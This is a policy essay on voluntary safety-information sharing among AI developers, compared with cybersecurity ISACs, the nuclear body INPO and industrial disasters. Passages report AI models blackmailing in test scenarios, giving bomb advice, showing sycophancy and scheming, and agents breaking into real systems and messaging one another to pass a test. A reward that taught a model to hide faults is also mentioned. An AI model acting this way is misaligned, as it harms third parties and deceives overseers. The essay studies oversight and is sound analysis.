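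Most known exchanges concern outsiders who attack, misuse or copy the members' models. This pattern is probably weaker than it looks from the public record, since members would be more secretive about their own failures than about a list of jailbreaks. Still, it would be surprising if companies shared both equally readily, because disclosing its own model's misbehaviour is much more damaging to a company than disclosing a jailbreak.

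### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Two of the members have shown that rivals can examine each other's failures, though they arranged this directly with each other. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. Each company switched off some of the external filters that would have interfered with the tests. They exchanged results before publication to avoid serious misunderstandings, and both published on 27 August.

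Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini and reported the results in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a version of Claude to play the user in thousands of simulated conversations and had Claude score the results. They found that o3 and o4-mini were, overall, aligned as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. When the test instructions encouraged cooperation, these two models sometimes gave detailed advice on making bombs or planning terrorist attacks, often after a simple direct request. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In the worst cases, models came to endorse what seemed to be a user's delusions.

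Anthropic also put the models into invented scenarios that gave them a chance to do harm. In a modified version of these tests, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9 per cent of samples and o4-mini in 1 per cent.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both did well at resolving conflicts between a user's request and the operator's instructions, slightly better than o3. They were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. On factual questions designed to provoke false answers, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more things up. In tests for scheming, roughly the covert pursuit of a goal, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates.

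Neither company treated these results as a precise ranking. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6 per cent of all transcripts. Anthropic also had no access to the private reasoning of OpenAI's models.

Most of the weaknesses Anthropic found matched problems OpenAI was already working on. OpenAI found the more unusual scenarios useful, such as those that tested whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders. Anthropic said that it had learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results and that testing OpenAI's models had improved its tools. Both companies described progress in newer models, but in their summaries of lessons, neither attributed a particular change to the other's findings.

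Unlike a message board, cross-testing can reveal a fault that the company responsible has not noticed or has chosen not to disclose. If Birch tested Alder's model, it could compare the model's fault reports with its programs and discover the problem that Alder's engineers had missed. But Birch would be testing a model that customers were already using, and it would see the model's behaviour but not the reward that caused it. Nor could Birch find a misconfigured machine in Alder's own test environment, the kind of fault with which Anthropic's 2026 incidents began.

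More than a year later, there is no public sign that the two companies have repeated the exercise. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run, though it thought common software and standards would make another round easier. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic were less keen on the format. They wrote that direct coordination takes a lot of organising and that they expected it to remain "a small part" of Anthropic's safety testing. They preferred to release test materials openly, so that any developer could use them without an agreement. Open release spreads the method widely, but a company that runs the tests privately can still withhold a bad result.

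Cooperation between the leading companies picked up after the summer of 2026. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in mid-September that the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. All three companies already belonged to the Forum, so their reported plan for a separate standards body suggests they want something the Forum does not currently provide.

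## What cybersecurity sharing centres show about voluntary exchange

Competing banks have warned one another about hackers since the late 1990s through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), which collects reports of attacks from its members and sends out alerts. Supporters of voluntary exchange among AI developers cite ISACs more than any other precedent. How well the precedent applies to AI developers depends on what ISAC members actually tell each other.

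### How a sharing centre works

In May 1998 President Clinton signed a directive on protecting critical infrastructure, meaning essential systems such as power grids and payment networks. Private companies owned most of these systems, so the government could not see every attack or repair every weakness itself. The directive encouraged the owners to set up a private centre for pooling warnings, but each sector built its own. Financial companies opened theirs, FS-ISAC, in 1999. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) describes these centres, known as ISACs, as central data-sharing hubs for owners and operators in sectors such as water, finance and healthcare.

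Companies join a sharing centre, usually for a fee. The centre's analysts collect reports from members, government agencies and security firms, check them, and send out what other members can use. A member that doesn't want its rivals to know about an attack can report it anonymously, and the analysts pass on the technical details without its name.

Messages also carry a label that fixes how far a recipient may pass them on. The sender chooses from the five labels of the Traffic Light Protocol:

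| Label | Who may see the message |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individual people who receive it |
| Amber+strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| Amber | The same people, plus clients of the organisation who need it |
| Green | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

The labels rely on trust and are not legally binding, though a member that ignores them can expect to receive less information in future. They would have been useful in July 2026, when Anthropic told its testing supplier, Irregular, that Claude had broken into real systems. An amber label would have let Irregular alert its other customers at once, while amber+strict would have stopped it from telling any of them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has already applied the protocol to AI. Dark Reading's *CISA's AI Playbook Pushes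 For More Information Sharing* reports that the agency included it in a voluntary playbook based on two exercises with more than 150 participants. CISA (2025) presented the playbook as protection against emerging threats to AI systems.

Suppose several employees of a bank receive a fake invoice by email. Opening it installs a program that sends their passwords to an unfamiliar internet address. The bank's security staff send FS-ISAC the address and the file's digital fingerprint, anonymously and with an amber label. An analyst checks that the address doesn't belong to a legitimate company, finds that two other banks have reported the same file, and alerts the members. A rival bank's software blocks the address and searches the past month's records for any computer that has contacted it. Nobody at the rival bank needs to know which bank sent the warning, how many of its employees opened the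 invoice, or why its email filter let the message through.

This warning passes every step where the note from Alder, the invented developer, was likely to stall. The bank's staff recognise an attack when they see one and can assume that the attacker will try other banks. Their lawyers have approved hundreds of similar reports. The centre knows where to send the alert, and a computer at the other end receives it first and acts on it immediately.

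### What the 2015 Act protects

Lawyers' approval is routine partly because of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which Congress passed in December 2015. It lets companies share "cyber threat indicators", meaning technical signs of an attack or a weakness, and "defensive measures" against them. They can share these with one another and with the government. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) sets out the main protections:

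- **Liability.** Companies are exempt from liability for monitoring their own systems for attacks and for disclosing personal information related to a threat. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that such monitoring might otherwise break rules on wiretapping or surveillance.
- **Antitrust.** Competitors do not break antitrust law by exchanging this information. Federal antitrust officials had already said in 2014 that such exchanges were unlikely to concern them.
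- **Public records.** Journalists, rivals and plaintiffs cannot use freedom-of-information laws to obtain what a company shares.
- **Secrets.** A company keeps its trade-secret protection and legal privilege in what it shares, and federal agencies may use the material only for cybersecurity purposes.

The Act doesn't require anyone to share, and its protections come with conditions. A company must share for a cybersecurity purpose and must first remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. To be protected from lawsuits over what it sends the government, it generally has to use the channel run by the Department of Homeland Security.

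The legal protection also covers only the sharing, not the failure behind it. If a bank ignores a known flaw and thieves empty its customers' accounts, the customers can still sue over the loss. Likewise, an AI developer that told its rivals about a badly run test could still be sued over harm the test caused.

The Act's definitions are based on threats to information systems. They probably cover the credentials and server names that OpenAI and Hugging Face compared in July, since a break-in is a threat whether a person or an AI agent carries it out. They are much less likely to cover Alder's discovery that its reward teaches a model to hide faults, because nobody's system is under attack. The definitions also exclude conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, which could matter to developers exchanging evidence about companies that copy their models.

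### Two lapses and another deadline

Congress passed the Act with a ten-year term, and it expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. After a second, much shorter lapse, President Trump signed a renewal on 3 February that ran to the end of September and applied retroactively to the first expiry, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). The renewal made no substantive changes, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026). A stopgap spending bill then extended the Act into December (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). As of 23 November, it was due to expire on 11 December (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing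 Law Lapse Twice*, 2026).

The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act to 2035 and add a definition of AI. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that 35 business associations support the extension, but that the Senate had not begun debating its own version of the bill by early November. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, will accept a long renewal only if it includes a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) explains that the defence bill's future is even more uncertain because Democrats are about to take control of both chambers.

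The first lapse in legal protection was a rough test of how much sharing depends on it. Experts had warned that sharing would stop. Some companies said they would continue and others declined to say, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) judged that the effect on sharing seemed limited. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) calls the legal obstacles a myth and argues that companies hold back because government clearinghouses don't give them timely, useful information.

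The lapse doesn't support so strong a claim, because it lasted six weeks and companies had good reason to expect a renewal. Security teams that have shared warnings for years can probably continue through a short gap, but AI developers have only just begun, and their lawyers have few established practices to rely on. Wiley Rein, a law firm that advises companies in this area, credits the Act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign against US telephone networks. That is hard to verify, since nobody knows how the companies would have responded without the Act.

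### The record of the government's automated exchange

According to SANS Institute, a security training organisation, CISA created Automated Indicator Sharing in 2016 so that participants' computers could exchange threat indicators in real time. The service should be a favourable test of voluntary sharing, because participants send standard, machine-readable technical data and have legal protection when they do.

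Participation grew at first, with the number of non-federal participants rising by 13 per cent in 2019 and 2020, according to a review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, DHS OIG (2022). The review found little improvement in the quality of the information. In an earlier audit, DHS OIG had blamed the poor quality partly on how few participants shared anything, and also on a shortage of staff and delays over technical standards.

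The exchange then shrank from 304 participants in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of indicators they shared fell by 93 per cent. According to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*, sharing fell mostly because one federal agency stopped contributing over unspecified security concerns. The inspector general also found that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors.

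The number of indicators shared recovered from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024, but one company accounted for most of the increase. It supplied 89 per cent of the public collection and 83 per cent of the federal one, according to HSToday's *OIG*. If those shares apply to the whole 10 million, everyone else supplied between 1 and 2 million, not much more than the total for 2023. The number of users was 65 per cent below its 2020 peak. DHS OIG found that CISA had not decided whether or how to continue the service.

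These figures suggest that most participants mainly read what a few others send. However, they come from a large, impersonal government feed, whereas an ISAC or the Frontier Model Forum is a smaller group whose members can get to know one another. A joint review by several inspectors general also judged sharing under the 2015 Act as a whole more favourably, calling it adequate despite some barriers, according to Mondaq's *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works But Barriers Remain*. The dependence on one or two contributors is the more worrying finding for AI developers. The Forum has only six members, so its exchange could lose much of its value if the member that shares the most stopped sharing.

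### The AI-ISAC

The Trump administration recommended an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Cybersecurity Dive reported at the time that the Department of Homeland Security would create and run it to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector.

The federal AI-ISAC was still being planned seven months later. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a memo on how to set it up was circulating among government agencies and that there was no timeline, according to Cybersecurity Dive. He wanted to get the design right so that the industry would not feel a need to build a parallel group. But the leading developers already had the Forum, and a private organisation had announced its own centre under the same name in October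 2025 (AI-ISAC, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches*, 2025). By late November 2026 there was no public sign that the federal centre had opened.

CISA has also become a weaker sponsor. By early 2026 it had lost about a third of its staff, and two ISACs that serve state and local governments had lost funding, according to CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same*. Geller (2026) found in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the agency was missing from public discussion of the president's new AI task force.

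The government has moved faster on a narrower scheme, Gold Eagle, which it launched in July 2026. Through this clearinghouse, AI developers and operators of essential services coordinate their work on flaws that AI models discover in other software. Developers of open-source models are taking part, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes how Gold Eagle checks reports, removes duplicates and speeds up repairs. The scheme does not cover faults in the AI models themselves. Industry groups say the administration has made clear that even this scheme depends on the 2015 Act.

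The task force's work on AI developers' own incidents concerns reporting to the government. One member is working on ways for developers to notify officials of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Rival developers would benefit only if officials shared the lessons with them.

### Attacks from outside and a model's own misconduct

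The bank's warning was easy to share because it described the attacker. A hostile internet address reveals nothing about how the victim runs its business, and a rival can block it without understanding the attack. A report of a company's own failure, however, is useful only if it describes the company's systems. The recipient must then work out whether the report applies to its own systems, and the repair may take weeks. Lawyers suing the company that shared the report may also be able to use the details that help a rival's engineers.

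Anonymity protects AI developers less than it protects financial firms. FS-ISAC, the financial sector's sharing centre, has thousands of members, so an unsigned report could have come from almost any of them. In an exchange among six AI developers, each recipient knows that an unsigned report came from one of the other five, and a few technical details may reveal which one.

Warnings about outside attackers fit the ISAC model well. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed what it believed to be the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out with very little human intervention. CNAS (2026), another think tank, cites the case as a reason to bring AI companies into sharing arrangements. Other developers could use the attackers' account details and methods from such a case to look for them among their own customers. Jailbreaks fit the model almost as well, though each developer has to test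 them on its own model.

An AI-ISAC might also have helped when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Through it, Hugging Face could have sent technical traces confidentially to every developer, and OpenAI might have recognised its own server before 20 July. But those traces would not have shown other developers why the agents went so far to pass a test, or that they had been leaving messages for one another.

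NIST may draw a similar line when it updates its guidance on responding to incidents. MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse and malfunction. A separate document would cover capable agents that exceed their task during training or testing. Mondaq, by contrast, treats sharing incident reports and sharing threat indicators between AI companies as similar to cybersecurity sharing. That may well be right under competition law, but permission to share doesn't give a company a reason to describe its own model's misconduct. Cybersecurity companies have mostly exchanged signs of attackers who threaten them all, so their experience is little evidence that AI developers would volunteer such accounts.

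## The case for an industry body that inspects its members

American nuclear utilities have told one another about their mistakes in detail since 1980 through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They created this private body after an accident that a warning from another plant could well have prevented. INPO also inspects every plant, grades it and gives the grade to the owner's chief executive. People who want something similar for AI argue that companies will be honest about their failures only if their peers can find those failures anyway and make the companies uncomfortable about them.

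### The warning before Three Mile Island

In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The valve is meant to release steam when the pressure in the reactor's cooling system gets too high, and then close. Because it stayed open, the system lost water and pressure, and emergency pumps began to replace the water. The operators saw a gauge showing the water level rising in one part of the system. They apparently concluded that there was too much water, and cut back the pumps when they should have left them running. The mistake had no serious consequences because the reactor was at only 9 per cent of full power and another valve stopped the leak after about 20 minutes.

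Engineers at Babcock and Wilcox, which had made the reactor, saw that the same mistake could be disastrous at full power. On 1 November 1977, Joseph Kelly wrote a memo proposing clearer guidance for customers about the pumps. A colleague replied that the operators had responded correctly, given their training. In February 1978, Bert Dunn, who managed the analysis of emergency cooling, raised the issue again in *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* (Dunn, 1978). He wrote that it was "mandatory" to keep the pumps at full flow until they could make up for the reactor's heat. Another manager then asked whether so much water could cause damage, and the company had not settled the question a year later.

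Two people outside the company had also noticed the danger. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, pointed it out in January 1978. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity company, sent his own analysis to the NRC and to Babcock and Wilcox. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that nobody passed any of this on to the utilities.

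On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators made the same mistake, cutting the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and much of the core overheated. The commission concluded that even with the valve stuck open, the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps alone. It estimated that the accident would cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the owner could repair the reactor. The reactor never ran again.

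At least four people had detected the problem and recognised that it was general, so the warning had got past two of the steps at which one from the invented developer Alder might have stopped. Trade secrets were not an obvious obstacle, since the manufacturer would have been writing to its own customers. Several people knew that operators needed new instructions, but none of them had the job of making sure that every plant got them. Babcock and Wilcox already had a legal duty to report certain safety defects, but that did not help. After the accident, the regulator investigated whether the company had breached that duty, according to the NRC's *Babcock & Wilcox NPGD/Possible Violation of 10 CFR Part 21*.

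This history is better evidence for an office that screens events and sends out lessons than for inspections. The case for inspections depends on what members do after they receive those lessons.

### How INPO works

The utilities founded INPO in December 1979, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other utilities spends roughly two weeks at each plant. They watch operators and maintenance crews, compare what they see with INPO's standards, and present the weaknesses they find to the owner's chief executive at an exit meeting. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

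The public does not see the grades, but at an annual meeting INPO's president shows the companies' chief executives how each company's plants have done, by name. A poor grade also costs money, because the utilities' insurer takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. The insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, is a mutual company that the utilities own, and it requires its members to belong to INPO.

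INPO's system for handling events is the part of the organization that would have mattered most in 1978. Plants report their problems to INPO, whose analysts look for the ones that could happen elsewhere. For the most serious, INPO writes a report with recommendations and sends it to every plant. The next inspection team checks whether the plant has carried them out. Plants across North America can now also search INPO's collection of old lessons with an AI assistant, according to an August announcement by the software company Atomic Canyon (2026).

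INPO's members accept this scrutiny partly because the results stay private, although outsiders have gone to court to obtain its reports. David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on INPO's advisory board, argues in the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) that INPO succeeded because it kept learning separate from punishment. That is broadly right about fines and legal orders, which INPO leaves to the NRC. But a grade that embarrasses a chief executive in front of his peers and raises his company's insurance bill is also a kind of punishment, and it probably works.

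### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

The political scientist Joseph Rees explained this pressure in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), his study of nuclear safety after Three Mile Island. Each utility had become a hostage of the others, because one more serious accident anywhere could end the whole industry. Executives who would normally have stayed out of another company's affairs now had a reason to interfere, and INPO gave them the facts they needed to do so. Rees also thought INPO's influence depended on the NRC, whose power to step in gave utilities a reason to listen to INPO first.

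His most important case is Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described its history in a confidential letter to a member of the company's board. The utility's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988), so outsiders can follow the pressure almost month by month.

INPO's inspectors found clear evidence of decline at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and told the chief executive. They came back early, in December 1985, and put the plant in the lowest category. Managers were defensive. In April 1986 Pate met the two top executives privately about a recent error with the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. He complained that the plant's operators had not been trained on similar events at other plants. The point of inspecting is to catch failures like this one, in which operators had not learned from experience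 the industry already had.

An inspection that October found some improvement, and INPO upgraded the plant from a 5 to a 4. The NRC shut the plant down on 31 March 1987, less than five months after the exit meeting, following reports that operators had been sleeping on shift.

INPO then increased its pressure. It formed a five-person industry panel to advise on the recovery. In August Pate told a committee of the company's board that the company had not fundamentally changed how it ran nuclear plants, and in September INPO gave Peach Bottom the lowest grade again. At the exit meeting the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

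In December the company refused to let INPO see its internal investigation. Pate insisted that a safety organisation had an inherent right to know the facts, and the company gave way. INPO's reviewer found about seven inches of interview notes, which described worse behaviour than the managers had reported. Witnesses described operators playing video games, rubber band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everybody there was asleep. Pate called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", according to *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom*, a history by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The chief executive and the president both left within months of his letter, and the plant stayed closed until 1989.

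INPO returned repeatedly, obtained a company's internal files, and told directors that their own senior managers were the problem, none of which a voluntary exchange among AI developers can do. But its pressure had failed for more than two years before the shutdown, and its inspectors had raised the grade shortly before the worst facts came out. The company changed its leadership only after the NRC had closed the plant. The NRC (1988) also demanded substantial changes at every level of the company before it would allow a restart, so the regulator may deserve as much credit as INPO.

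### Whether INPO made plants safer

American nuclear plants have run better since 1979. In 2010 James Ellis, then INPO's president, told the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that the typical plant in the early 1980s had seven automatic shutdowns a year, each a sign that something had gone wrong, and produced about 63 per cent of its maximum output. By 2010, he said, the typical plant had no automatic shutdowns and produced more than 90 per cent.

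Serious accidents are the better measure, but they are rare. The Three Mile Island commission pointed out that, by the estimates in a 1974 safety study, an accident like it should have been expected within the industry's first 400 or so reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). The United States has since accumulated more than 4,000 reactor-years without another. If the risk had stayed at about one in 400 per reactor-year, around ten such accidents would have been expected, and the chance of having none would be well under 1 in 10,000. The 1974 estimates were uncertain, but something very likely made the plants much safer.

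It is much harder to say how much of this was due to INPO. Every utility joined, so there are no plants outside it to compare with. The NRC tightened its rules on training, equipment and emergency procedures in the same years. From the late 1990s many states also opened their electricity markets, which rewarded owners for keeping reactors running and led some of the better operators to buy weaker plants. INPO supplied Ellis's figures, and Victor gives none for his claim that INPO made the industry safer. Peach Bottom suggests to me that INPO and the NRC worked mainly in combination, in which case there may be no separate INPO effect to find.

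The best-known failure also happened at Davis-Besse, the plant where the 1977 warning began. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid. Only an inner lining less than a centimetre thick was holding in the pressure. This time a warning had arrived, because the NRC had alerted the industry the year before after other reactors developed cracks in the same area. The owner persuaded the NRC to let it run the reactor until 16 February 2002 before inspecting it, and later accepted that employees had given the regulator false information.

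The acid had been leaking for years while both INPO and the NRC were inspecting the plant. The two layers of oversight were less independent than they looked, because the owner could mislead both with the same account. An AI inspectorate would have the same weakness if it relied on records the developer had selected.

### The conditions behind INPO's success

INPO began in an industry with almost no competition for customers. Most utilities had a regional monopoly, so Philadelphia Electric lost nothing by showing its control room to an engineer from California. OpenAI could lose a great deal by giving Anthropic's engineers two weeks with its training staff. Elon Musk has proposed that rival labs test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), but that requires access only to a finished model. An inspection like INPO's would cover how the company trains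 its models and how it responds to alarms.

Victor expects that few AI firms will want to lend their key employees or risk their intellectual property, so he suggests a permanent staff of well-paid engineers instead. A permanent staff would protect secrets better, but it would lose an advantage of INPO's model, in which visiting engineers take what they learn back to their own plants. INPO survived the opening of electricity markets, so a similar body can apparently withstand some competition once companies are used to it. Starting one among fierce competitors is likely to be harder.

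The fear that one company's accident will ruin the others is also weaker in AI. Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, argues in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, however, that the largest AI firms are exposed to one another's failures too. After Three Mile Island, he notes, public support for nuclear energy in the United States was 46 per cent, down from 69 per cent two years earlier, though only one plant had failed. An AI catastrophe might well have a similar effect. Smaller incidents may not, because a customer worried about one company's model can switch to another's the same day. California's lawsuit over the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents names only OpenAI.

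Victor himself thinks that no AI incident so far has been bad enough to inspire serious self-regulation. Industry leaders also don't agree that they share a common danger. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the recent warnings about AI irresponsible, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Peer pressure will have little effect on companies whose leaders don't believe they share the danger.

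AI developers most resemble the utilities in how similar their systems are to one another. American reactors came from four main manufacturers and fell into two basic types, so a stuck valve at one plant was relevant to many others. Leading AI models also have a lot in common, and the same setup mistakes affected tests of models from four companies this year. But a reactor stays much the same for decades, while AI developers release new models every few months. An inspection every two years would miss several generations of models, so inspectors would have to be present more or less all the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed something similar, with evaluators embedded inside companies, though Victor objects that such evaluators lack the necessary independence.

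The case for an industry body is weakest where it depends on a regulator. Bhardwaj argues that private coordination works only with public authority behind it, and the Peach Bottom case supports his argument. No American agency can withdraw an AI developer's licence, because developers don't need one. The White House accord includes some of the right measures, and companies that signed it have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January, as CNA reported on 3 December. But the accord is voluntary, so an auditor who finds a problem can't take it to anyone with the power to shut an operation down.

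This could change. An expert panel convened by California's governor recommended in November giving state officials the power to order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous AI system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Australia plans a regulator for frontier AI with significant penalties, as Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Both are still proposals. Of the four conditions, I expect a credible regulator to matter most, because fear of one can compensate when some of the others are missing.

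### The planned standards authority

The idea of an industry body for AI became a concrete plan in 2026. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release and get most of its money from the industry. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a standards body before Amodei called publicly for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

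*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) describes the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI in detail. The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also define how companies should carry out their existing safety promises. The working group had discussed candidates to lead the authority, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not yet approached all of them.

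The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. A draft executive order would have provided it, but Stan reports that the order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The White House then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved, according to 李.

No news report had confirmed a launch by 4 December 2026, though the companies' target date had not yet passed. The table compares what is known about their plan with INPO.

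| | INPO | Planned AI standards authority |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Every US nuclear utility | Three founders; membership rules undecided |
| Inspection | Its own teams, with engineers from other plants | Outside auditors that it certifies; its own testing role undecided |
| Grades | Shown to all members' chief executives | None reported |
| Incidents | Sends lessons to every plant and checks that they act | Rules for reporting; no reported system for passing on lessons |
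| Pressure on members | Peers, insurance costs, appeals to the board | Enforcement powers not yet announced |
| Government behind it | A regulator that can close a plant | None |

On this evidence, the authority would be weaker than INPO and in some ways a different kind of body. It would set standards and approve auditors, but a developer with a good audit could still know nothing about a rival's near miss. Adding a screening office would be fairly cheap, and the history of Three Mile Island suggests it should come first.

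FINRA, the model for the plan, is not a reassuring comparison either. American securities firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA by law, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. FINRA can fine a member or bar someone from the business. A voluntary authority without government oversight would copy FINRA's structure but lack the legal backing that gives FINRA its power.

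Another problem is limited membership. 李 reports that the founders don't expect to include Meta or many developers of open-source models in the first round of assessments, though a model that became capable enough could fall under the standards later. INPO, by contrast, could claim to speak for its industry because everyone had joined. Critics also worry that a body run by the three leading developers could threaten competition. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to those labs writing them.

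Outside auditors can be less independent when the companies they audit choose and pay them. Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that they keep getting work. INPO is also funded by its members, but a utility that dislikes its grade cannot replace INPO with another inspector. The California panel recommended that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies instead of letting the companies choose. Either the state or the new authority could assign them, which would give auditors of AI companies some of the independence that INPO's inspectors have.

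## What chemical and offshore oil companies did after Bhopal and Deepwater Horizon

Nuclear utilities could be open with one another because they rarely competed for customers, but chemical and oil companies do compete. Bhopal damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, and Deepwater Horizon did the same to offshore oil. Before each disaster, a company involved had a written warning of much the same danger. After Bhopal, the chemical industry set up a safety programme that economists have since studied in detail. After Deepwater Horizon, a presidential commission urged offshore oil companies to create their own version of INPO, but they set up a weaker organization.

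### Union Carbide's review of its West Virginia plant

On 11 September 1984, Union Carbide managers received an internal safety review of their plant in Institute, West Virginia, which made methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical used to produce pesticides. The reviewers feared that water could leak into a storage tank and start a runaway reaction, which produces heat faster than the plant can remove it. According to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Waxman Hits Carbide on Leak Perils", an internal memo of that date also included the concern that staff would not respond in time to save the tank.

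Less than three months later, water entered a tank of the same chemical at the company's plant in Bhopal, India. *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator, HSE, reports that at 11 p.m. the pressure in the tank was higher than usual but still within its working range. By 12.15 a.m. it was rising rapidly, and a relief valve then released a cloud of gas that drifted over nearby housing. More than 40 tons escaped, according to the National Academies' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012). Early reports put the number of deaths at more than 2,000, and later estimates are much higher.

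The Los Angeles Times (1985) called the two plants virtually identical. *Rethinking Bhopal*, published by the Bhopal Medical Appeal, which campaigns for the victims, says the company used blueprints from the Institute plant to build the one in Bhopal. The warning resembles the accident closely but not exactly. The review described cooling water leaking from a condenser, while how water entered the Bhopal tank is still disputed.

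The Los Angeles Times' *Carbide Denies W. Virginia Plant Is a Threat* reports that Union Carbide played down the review after Congressman Henry Waxman released it in January 1985, and denied that the Institute plant was a hazard to its neighbours. Critics say that the company never sent the review to Bhopal, which is plausible but harder to establish than the review's existence. Even if a copy had arrived, the Bhopal managers would have had less than three months to act on it.

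### Transocean's near miss in the North Sea

The second warning is better documented. An offshore rig's crew controls a well by filling it with heavy drilling fluid, called mud, whose weight holds back the oil and gas below. Before finishing some jobs, the crew replaces much of the mud with lighter seawater and relies on a barrier, such as a valve or cement, to keep the well closed. The crew first tests the barrier by lowering the pressure above it and checking whether anything flows in.

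On 23 December 2009 Sedco 711, a rig owned by the drilling contractor Transocean, was working on a North Sea field operated by Shell. A barrier in the well had passed its test but failed while the crew was pumping in seawater, and gas entered the pipe leading up to the rig. Mud sprayed across the deck, and some workers ran to the lifeboats before the crew shut the well. Nobody was hurt. The near miss gave Transocean 11.2 days of extra work and cost it more than £5 million.

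Four months later, Transocean's Deepwater Horizon was preparing to leave BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. This time the test repeatedly showed that oil and gas were entering the well, but the people in charge explained the readings away and went on replacing mud with seawater. The well blew out on 20 April 2010, killing eleven people and causing the largest oil spill in US waters.

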